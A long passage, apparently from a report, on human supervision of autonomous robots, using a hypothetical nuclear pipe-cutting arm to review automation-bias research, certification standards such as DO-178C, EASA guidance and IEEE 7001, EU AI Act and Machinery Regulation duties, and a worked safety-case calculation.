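Reviews of this research seem to reach contradictory conclusions. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found a promising effect across 17 experiments. A statistical review of 81 studies by Sargent, Walters and Wickens found, according to Pharmer and colleagues, a large improvement in accuracy and a medium one in speed. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, identified 46 eligible experiments and found little evidence that transparency generally improves performance.

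One cause is the choice of comparison. Sargent and colleagues grouped raw data, confidence ratings and advance instructions about how a system works, while Rajabiyazdi separated studies by how many types of information researchers added. Her main result came from ten studies that added a single type. She writes on her project page, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, that these do not show an average improvement in task performance. This does not rule out an improvement, because with ten varied studies the average could be moderately positive and still too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

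The reviews also combine very different tasks. Van de Merwe and colleagues include people who only watched a self-driving car, people who chose between plans for defending a base, and operators who ran a simulated nuclear plant. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, could make any of these averages too high, and Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for it.

The most important difference for a supervisor is how performance is measured. In the 1,000-action example, overall accuracy improved by almost five percentage points, but the number of wrong approvals hardly changed. This would count as a success in a review that averages accuracy, or in one that treats following a good aid more often as a benefit.

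In 2025, Tatasciore and colleagues avoided much of this by pooling six of their group's own experiments, which all used nearly the same vehicle task. More detail improved hit rates, sensitivity and speed, and reduced workload, but it also increased the bias towards agreeing and did not improve correct rejections. This is the clearest answer available on whether transparency helps supervisors catch errors, though it comes from one group and one task.

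Results on other tasks are mixed. Van de Merwe and colleagues report experiments in which more transparency helped people refuse wrong proposals as well as accept right ones. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which more transparency made people worse at refusing wrong proposals.

### Students and professionals

Twelve of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe's review tested non-experts. Students may try less hard than someone responsible for a reactor, and they have little practice. In the second of Tatasciore and colleagues' 2025 experiments, more detail made no difference in the first block of 50 missions, but by the third block, people given more detail had higher hit rates and better sensitivity. A supervisor who uses the same display for months might gain more from it.

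But experience does not remove automation bias. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. It also cites a study in which radiologists misread mammograms after a supposed AI program suggested the wrong answer. The clinicians and radiologists could examine the heart trace or the X-ray themselves, just as the arm's supervisor can examine the photo of the gauge.

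### Recommendations and live robot actions

When participants in an experiment must decide on every recommendation, they are sure to notice each one. Approval requests work in almost the same way, since the robot waits for an answer. But a supervisor of a live robot may also have to notice, without being asked, that something is going wrong.

Van de Merwe and colleagues describe three experiments with licensed nuclear operators that show how much the arrangement of displays can matter. In two of them, displays showed what the automation was doing to individual components, partly on the same screens as the components. Operators responded faster and with less effort. In the third, an automatic system ran the whole plant and reported its activities on separate displays. Operators detected fewer problems in the plant and checked plant information less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest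 that the extra displays drew attention away from the plant. The type of automation also differed, so the position of the displays may not fully explain the result.

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) studied 24 US Army aviators who handled several tasks at once, some of which an automatic system could take over. When the display showed the state of the automation and its reasons, the aviators had a higher workload and understood the situation less well than with a plain display.

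Aviators relied on the automation more appropriately when they could decide whether to hand over a task than when the system took it over. The researchers recommend a plain display by default, with the reasons available on demand.

The experiment did not test whether aviators refuse wrong proposals, so it provides little evidence about what an approval request should contain. It does suggest that the system should not fill the screen with explanations of one arm's camera movements while the supervisor is deciding about a cut by another arm.

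Finding errors was also easier in the vehicle experiments than in real supervision, because the graphs showed the aid's actual calculations and a careful person could find every error by comparing them with the map. A neural controller's written reasons may not match its actual calculations, and even a faithful display can lack the fact that matters, such as the leak in valve 3.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

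Tatasciore and colleagues tested whether letting people choose when to see more detail makes them more accurate, since someone who asks for information might read it more carefully. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants were no more accurate when they could choose than when the researchers fixed the level of detail. They asked for more detail on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although they did not have to wait for it. In the first experiment 16% never asked for it, and in the second 24% never did.

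Missions in the first experiment were also labeled low or high risk, and students lost more of their bonus for a wrong choice on a high-risk mission. They asked for more detail on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones, a difference that may be due to chance. They asked more often when a mission looked difficult. This is a problem for critical actions because a dangerous case can look easy, as when a pipe is full but its gauge is stuck, and the supervisor may not ask for detail. The approval screen should therefore show from the start the evidence for any belief that would be dangerous if wrong.

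Higher stakes may sometimes make people more careful. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of bonus. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, participants in that study checked the advice more on high-risk missions and rejected more of the wrong recommendations. The 2025 experiment did not reproduce that result, so a red "high risk" label is a weak safeguard by itself.

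Telling people to be careful has rarely worked well. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), the software detected when participants trusted the aid too much or too little, then told them to slow down and check the display. These prompts did not improve accuracy, but giving more detail about the aid's reasoning did. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports little success from warning people about automation bias, prompting them to verify, or letting them experience system failures. Some people looked at the information that exposed an error and still missed the error.

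Explaining the machine's rules in advance has a more encouraging result. In their first experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that the ship's aid took the collision regulations into account, which an earlier version had ignored.

| | Earlier version | Aid that considers the regulations, with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to turn followed (left and right combined) | 66% | 72% |
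| Wrong advice followed | 85% | 68% |

Both figures improved. The increase in the first row came from advice to turn left, which goes against the usual rule at sea, while compliance with advice to turn right fell from 89% to 82%. The aid had also changed along with the explanation, the participants were different people, and each saw only four wrong recommendations. The students still followed two thirds of the wrong advice. Teaching a supervisor which conditions the arm checks before a cut, and which it never checks, would take little effort and seems worth trying.

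Letting supervisors correct a decision they have just made can also help. In searches for rare targets, people sometimes press the usual key out of habit and immediately realise their mistake. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* describes an experiment in which people missed fewer targets when they could correct their answers. Later studies found only a marginal benefit when the search was difficult. After approval, the arm could wait a few seconds before starting the blade, while the screen shows a cancel button. This would let a supervisor cancel an accidental approval, but it probably wouldn't help one who had misread a gauge.

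A more radical design gives people the information without a recommendation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment around this idea in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, because a recommendation may itself encourage automation bias. A robot that requests permission to cut a pipe is already recommending the cut, but its screen could still show the photo of the gauge and have the supervisor enter the reading before the software reveals its own. The software would then block the cut if the two readings disagreed. This would take a few seconds per request and force a check that many participants in these experiments seem to have skipped.

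A site will need to measure the effect of any remedy it adopts, and ten real errors in 1,000 requests are too few for that. Trainers could add wrong proposals with the blade disabled and count how many the supervisor refuses. But 15 refusals out of 20 would still be consistent with a true correct rejection rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%, so the site would have to combine results from many sessions before relying on the figure.

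## Certification and legal duties of oversight

A site can test how many wrong cuts its own supervisors refuse, but a certifier may also have to agree that the arm is safe enough before it starts work. A certifier is an authority or accredited body, outside the company that built the system, that examines the evidence and decides whether people may use the system for a stated purpose. Certifiers agree a plan in advance, audit the records and watch some of the developer's tests, but rarely repeat them all. In Britain's nuclear industry, the company that runs the site writes a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Office for Nuclear Regulation then assesses it.

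### Tracing a requirement to the code

Aviation has the most developed way to produce such evidence for software. DO-178C, a standard from the American body RTCA, sets objectives for developers of aircraft software. The more harm a failure could do, the more objectives apply, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft. Many concern traceability, which means developers must link each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it.

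The standard doesn't apply to a robot arm on the ground, but the arm's BDI agent shows how the method works. Suppose engineers have added a second check of the line after the supervisor approves the cut.

| Link in the chain | Content |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The arm must not cut a line that contains liquid |
| Software requirement | After approval, the agent orders a cut only if it believes the line is empty |
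| Code | `context: approved(P) and empty(line_of(P))` |
| Test | Approve the cut, then raise the gauge reading. The agent must not order the cut |

Auditors can also follow the links from the code back to the requirements. If an auditor finds the extra condition `or maintenance_mode` with no corresponding requirement, the developers have to justify it or remove it. Otherwise the arm might cut a full pipe because a technician left maintenance mode on.

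Developers also have to show that their tests exercise the code thoroughly. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough for the line of code above:

| Approved? | Line believed empty? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Cut |
| No | Yes | No cut |
| Yes | No | No cut |

Comparing the first row with each of the others shows that both conditions matter. A decision with 20 conditions usually needs about 21 such tests, although the conditions have more than a million combinations. A supplement to DO-178C lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs, such as those from a model checker.

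The chain from the software requirement down to the test holds for the agent's decision. It is weaker at the top, because the system requirement is about liquid and the software requirement is about the agent's belief. As with a proof about the agent, engineers need separate evidence that the belief is true.

The chain also leaves out the supervisor. Mavridou and colleagues cite DO-178C as an example of the verifiable requirements needed for critical work, but argue that current requirements focus on technical correctness and don't adequately cover teamwork. A developer could fully trace the requirement "wait for approval" and still give the supervisor a screen that makes a bad cut look safe.

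### Where the chain breaks for a trained network

A neural controller's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers. Nearly every line runs for every camera image, so a single picture of a pipe could produce almost complete code coverage. The controller's behaviour depends on the network's weights, which are numbers learned in training, and there may be billions of them. No engineer can point to the weights that implement "do not cut a line that contains liquid", or say which requirement justifies a particular weight.

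The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) addresses this in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. EASA keeps the usual requirements for the system as a whole but accepts that the parts that learn need different methods, which it calls learning assurance. The evidence shifts to the training data, the learning process, and tests of whether the network copes with data it has not seen. For a network that reads gauges, the chain might become:

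1. The arm works in light levels from 50 to 500 lux, with dials up to 40% covered in dirt.
2. The training and test images cover that whole range, and people have checked their labels.
3. The network misreads at most 1 in 1,000 dials in a separate set of test images.

This evidence is useful, but it concerns the error rate across many images. The BDI agent's chain shows which condition prevents a particular cut, whereas the list above can't show why the network read one dirty dial as zero. The list may also omit a condition that matters, such as condensation on the glass.

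*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies a key remaining challenge in linking the operating conditions of the whole system, those of its learned part, and the network itself. It adds that regulators have issued no guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting EASA's objectives.

EASA therefore limits where developers may use learned components. It will at first reject any application that puts networks trained on labelled examples in items at the two highest assurance levels, A and B, and it will accept networks that learn without labels only at level D. If a nuclear regulator adopted a similar limit, a network probably could not make the final decision on a cut that might release radioactive liquid.

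The same paper notes that high safety standards are pushing some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, the family to which BDI agents belong. This is some evidence that traceability has commercial value as well as academic appeal, although the paper doesn't say how many applicants are involved.

### Reactions, rules and principles

A robot that combines a symbolic agent with a neural controller needs more than one kind of evidence. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2021), Michael Fisher, the computer scientist who advised keeping verified agents small, and colleagues propose dividing the certification work among three layers of an autonomous system's behaviour. The table gives examples and evidence for the arm.

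| Layer | What it covers | Example | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Fast responses and low-level control | Keep the force on the blade below 40 newtons | Control theory, physical tests, a runtime monitor |
| Rules | Explicit requirements, often from a regulator | Never cut without approval | Traceability, model checking |
| Principles | Priorities when the rules conflict or run out | Limiting a spill matters more than finishing the job | Checks of the stated priorities, review by people |

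For a crewed aircraft, authorities certify the machine and license the pilot, who is largely responsible for the upper two layers. A robot that chooses its own actions takes over part of the pilot's job without having passed a pilot's licensing exam, so the certifier has to find other evidence for those layers.

Suppose liquid starts to leak while the saw is halfway through a pipe. One rule requires the arm to stay still until the supervisor answers, and another requires it to keep the blade out of liquid. With a symbolic agent, engineers can write down which rule takes priority, and a certifier can read and dispute their choice. With a neural controller that covers all three layers, the priority exists only as a tendency in the network's behaviour, so the certifier would have to infer it from tests.

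The framework still requires people to decide what counts as a good principle. It also depends on a clear division between layers, which is hard to maintain when the same vision-language-action (VLA) model both identifies the pipe and moves the saw.

Fisher also worked on a set of principles for autonomous robots in hazardous environments, with co-authors including staff of the Office for Nuclear Regulation. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, the principles recommend that developers make a robot's autonomous parts as transparent and as easy to verify as possible, and show operators that these parts deserve their trust. These are recommendations rather than rules, and "as possible" is vague. A developer could argue that a VLA is as transparent as a VLA can be, and a regulator could reply that the developer could have used a symbolic agent instead. The regulator's reading seems closer to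 the aim, at least for choosing which pipe to cut, because a readable alternative exists for that decision.

### Measuring transparency with IEEE 7001

Certifiers need a test for words such as "transparent" before they can use them. IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, is meant to provide one. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) describes an earlier draft of the standard. The draft has a transparency scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. An assessor decides whether the feature for a given level is present.

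In shortened form, the levels for users of robots are:

| Level | What the robot's makers must provide |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual that describes how the robot behaves in different circumstances |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" |
| 5 | Not defined |

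The user levels don't build on each other, so a robot can have level 2 without level 1. The levels for accident investigators are cumulative. At level 2 the robot logs sensor readings, commands and movements, at level 3 it also logs its high-level decisions, and at level 4 it also logs the reasons for those decisions.

Winfield and colleagues score a fictional robot teddy bear called RoboTED, which recognises faces, holds conversations and crawls:

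| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents and an interactive online guide |
| Public | 1 | It announces that it is a robot when it wakes |
| Certifiers | 2 | A toy safety certificate, and documents on the design and its validation |
| Investigators | 2 | A data log |
| Lawyers | 2 | An assessment of ethical risks |

The bear's makers added the data log only after the ethical risk assessment recommended it. The IEEE 7001 draft scores a robot separately for each group because the groups need different things. A robot complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a claim of compliance means very little unless the manufacturer also publishes the score for each group.

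The pipe-cutting arm could score well on this scale. Its BDI log would support level 3 for users and level 4 for investigators, and a dry run would support level 4 for users. However, none of the defined user levels requires the robot to give a reason before it acts. The answer to "Why did you just do that?" comes after the pipe is cut, and asking "what would you do if…?" helps only a supervisor who already suspects a problem. An arm that explains itself after each cut would rate higher than one that comes with only a manual, even though neither warns anyone before cutting.

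The draft defines transparency as information honest and relevant to the causes of a decision, which is close to requiring faithful explanations. However, checking that a "why" button exists is much easier than checking that its answers are honest. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that some higher levels need techniques that developers could not yet readily apply, and that explanations can make people overconfident.

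### Aviation guidance on when to explain

EASA's guidance comes closest of those covered here to addressing the moment before an action. Issue 02 sorts systems by who decides and who acts. At Level 1, the machine helps and the human carries out every action. At Level 2, the machine can carry out actions while the human keeps full oversight and can override it. A robotic arm that cuts after a human approves would resemble Level 2. At Level 3, the machine has full authority, and a human monitors it remotely or not at all.

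For systems above the simplest type, EASA lists objectives for explanations. Four of them bear directly on an approval request:

- **Relevance (EXP-12).** The user should be able to use the explanation to judge whether the decision is appropriate. It might include the goal, the factors the system considered and the sources of its data.
- **Timing (EXP-15).** The developer should decide when the explanation appears, based on how urgent the situation is and what the user needs.
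- **Detail on request (EXP-16).** The user should be able to ask for more.
- **Validity (EXP-17).** The developer should make sure that the explanation is valid.

EASA gives the example of a system that can lower an aircraft's undercarriage. The system should inform the crew before it does so, because lowering the wheels changes how the aircraft performs. In an emergency, an explanation can wait until afterwards. A robot arm should likewise inform its supervisor before cutting a pipe, because the cut changes the site permanently and the arm can wait.

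The validity objective is one sentence long and comes with no suggested method for meeting it. The log of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent could satisfy it, but the written reasoning of a vision-language-action (VLA) model would first have to pass tests in which engineers change the stated reasons. An authority that applied the objective strictly could reject many of today's written explanations.

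EASA published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, but they are not yet binding. EASA says they respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

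A proposed Issue 03 of the guidance, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June, adds symbolic AI, reinforcement learning and Level 3 systems. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) warned that merely placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. For the arm, that would mean asking whether the role is realistic on the night when four requests arrive at once.

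### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has two articles that matter most to a supervisor. Both apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 13 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must come with instructions that describe its accuracy, its limits, the measures for human oversight and, where applicable, any features that help to explain its output.

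Article 14 covers oversight. People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

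For most systems, this means that a human supervisor must be able to understand the system and stop it. Neither article requires a robot to state its reasons before each action or to wait for approval. A robotic arm that makes cuts without approval might comply if it has a good manual, a live status display and a stop button.

The Act requires prior approval only when a remote biometric identification system finds a match, which two people must normally confirm separately before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers were therefore willing to require a check before action where they considered the risk high enough, but they chose not to require one for machines in general.

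The two articles do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

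| Systems | Examples | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | Safety components in the supply of gas or electricity | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I | AI safety components in lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union also clarified an exemption for existing designs. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. The explanation in the amending law doesn't settle whether retraining a robot's neural network would count as a significant change, although retraining could change which pipes the robot cuts.

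### Machinery that must communicate what it plans and why

Most robot arms sold in the EU are machinery, which the July amendment moved to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply directly. Articles 13 and 14 are not among them. Instead, the European Commission must adopt acts that add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the effect will depend on what those acts contain.

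The Machinery Regulation starts to apply on 20 January 2027, according to cecheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. It contains the clearest legal requirement for a machine to give reasons before it acts. The ergonomics rules in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) require certain autonomous machines, where relevant, to communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, and give as examples "what it is going to do and why". For the arm, this would cover both the planned action, "cut pipe 14", and the reason for it, the belief that line 3 is empty.

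The requirement does not specify how early the message must come or whether the stated reason must be the real one, and it does not make the machine wait for an answer. It applies to machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Read literally, this wording may exclude BDI agents with handwritten plans, which could comply most easily. It is unclear whether it covers a neural network that stops learning before delivery.

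A separate rule covers autonomous machines that move around, such as the rover in the nuclear waste store. A remote supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and surroundings, with alerts to present or imminent dangers. The supervisor must be able to stop the machine or send it to a safe position, and the machine must not run while this supervisory function is off. These are strong requirements for understanding and stopping the machine, but they do not require it to give reasons for its decisions.

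The regulation also requires software-based safety systems to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. These records help an inspector more than a supervisor.

Neither EU law governs the use of a robot arm at Sellafield or Fukushima, because both sites are outside the EU. Even within the EU, the Machinery Regulation excludes machines for nuclear installations if complying could undermine nuclear safety. The same arm in an EU chemical plant would have to meet the rules.

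### Autonomous weapons and human judgment

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, as revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define those levels numerically or require a human to approve every use of force. Its definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems that, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

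The directive requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, review by senior officials before development and again before use. The interface must be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Like the AI Act, the directive requires operators to be able to understand and deactivate the system, but neither requires the system to give reasons before each action.

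One of its rules, which resembles an approved plan with limits, requires a weapon to complete its engagement within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. A robot arm that requests human input again after 30 minutes follows the same pattern. With this approach, people make most of their judgments before the mission, when the operator has time to think but doesn't yet know what the machine will encounter.

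### A developer that rules out critical use

A developer can also restrict use by contract, without waiting for a regulator. In the July 2026 model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner that sends tool calls to a separate movement model, Google DeepMind tells users to apply discretion before using the robotics models in production, commercial or public settings. It bars safety-critical applications, including healthcare, transportation and any other area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death, injury or property damage.

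Cutting pipes in a reactor clearly falls in the last category. So do many ordinary factory jobs, since a strong robot arm can injure someone by dropping a box. The card makes no exception for robots with a human supervisor, so a site that wanted to use ER 2 to choose which pipe to cut would have to explain in its safety case why it was ignoring the supplier's terms.

A certifier needs evidence for a specific use, and the supplier has declined to support any critical use of ER 2. This restriction doesn't show that ER 2 is more dangerous than its competitors. The card reports significant gains on tests of following safety instructions and monitoring human safety, and a company may bar critical uses to limit its liability.

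### A small safety case for the arm

Suppose the site has to show that the arm will cut a full pipe at most once in 10,000 cuts. Tests in a mock-up suggest that the software proposes such a cut once in 100, so the other safeguards have to reduce the risk a hundredfold.

An obvious argument is that a trained supervisor approves every cut. In the vehicle experiments, people refused about 73% of wrong recommendations and let through 27%. If the arm's supervisors did as well, the risk would fall by a factor of

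1 ÷ (1 − 0.73) = 3.7

The arm would then cut a full pipe about once in 370 cuts. To reduce that risk a hundredfold, supervisors would have to refuse 99% of wrong cuts. If they became less watchful because wrong cuts are rare, and refused only half of them, the risk would halve.

For comparison, IEC 61508, a widely used standard for electronic safety systems, requires at least a tenfold reduction in risk at its lowest level for protective functions that act no more than once a year. The arm's supervisor would face wrong proposals more than once a year, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that approval alone is weak protection by industrial standards.

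A second supervisor seems like an easy fix. If the two made mistakes independently, both would miss only 0.27 × 0.27, or about 7%, and the risk would fall almost fourteenfold. But they would be looking at the same screen. Suppose 20% of the wrong cuts leave no visible sign, perhaps because the plant drawing puts pipe 14 on the wrong line. Both supervisors will miss all of these. The first supervisor's other misses are the remaining 7%, out of the 80% that are visible. The share that both miss is then

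0.20 + 0.80 × (0.07 ÷ 0.80)² = 0.206

The second person raises the reduction from 3.7 to only about 4.9. A different kind of evidence helps far more:

| Safeguard | Share of remaining wrong cuts it misses | Full pipes cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 in 100 |
| Supervisor approves each cut | 27% | 1 in 370 |
| Separate pressure sensor can block the saw | 10% | 1 in 3,700 |
| Arm drills a small test hole first | 10% | 1 in 37,000 |

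The figures for the last two safeguards are invented, and the multiplication is valid only if each safeguard catches the same share of the remaining errors as it would by itself. The site would have to justify that assumption. For example, the sensor must not share a pipe connection with gauge 3, because one blockage could then disable both. The site would also have to show that any leak from the test hole is small enough to contain.

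If those assumptions hold, the sensor and the test hole provide the required hundredfold reduction without the supervisor. The supervisor may still catch problems that no one designed a sensor for, such as the leak the night shift mentioned. But the safety case should treat approval as a modest extra safeguard, not as a reason to omit a sensor.

### Can anyone test "effective" oversight?

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it sets no error rate, response time or number of robots per person. The Act's rule on training requires companies to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but the European Union now states that they need not guarantee any specific level of it.

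An inspector could check for features such as a stop button, a readable display, and a warning about automation bias in the manual. These checks are inexpensive and repeatable, and they would identify a robot that nobody can stop. However, a display would still pass even if supervisors using it approved nine out of ten of the robot's wrong cuts.

Measuring what supervisors do is harder but possible. A regulator could require supervisors to reduce wrong cuts tenfold, and ask the site to test this by inserting wrong proposals while the blade is disabled. If supervisors refused all 29 of 29 wrong proposals, the site could be 95% confident that they refuse at least 90%. The test would also need to count refusals of correct proposals, because otherwise a supervisor who refused everything would get a perfect score.

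If only one proposal in 100 is wrong, as in the safety case, testing a supervisor on 29 wrong proposals would take about 2,900 requests, or 73 hours at 1.5 minutes each. To demonstrate a hundredfold reduction, supervisors would have to refuse all 299 wrong proposals in a test, which would take almost 750 hours. Trainers could save time by inserting more wrong proposals, but supervisors would then expect errors and look harder. Even a supervisor who refuses 95% of wrong proposals on average would have only a 23% chance of refusing all 29, so a fair test would be longer and allow a few misses.

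Some lawyers and engineers may object that a number misrepresents the purpose of Article 14. Oversight is also meant to cover unforeseen situations, and trainers can insert only the errors they have thought of. The words "appropriate and proportionate" suggest that lawmakers wanted to leave room for judgment. These are reasonable objections to relying on a single number, but weaker objections to measuring at all, because a supervisor who misses half of the familiar errors is unlikely to do much better with unfamiliar ones.

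Responsibility for the result is harder to settle because the AI Act divides the duties of oversight. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the organisation that uses it must assign competent, trained people with the authority to act. A manufacturer's screen might pass a test with one supervisor and two robot arms, and a site could then give one supervisor six. A certificate for effective oversight would therefore need to state the number of robots, the rate of requests and the training of the people in the test, and a site that changed any of these would have to test again.
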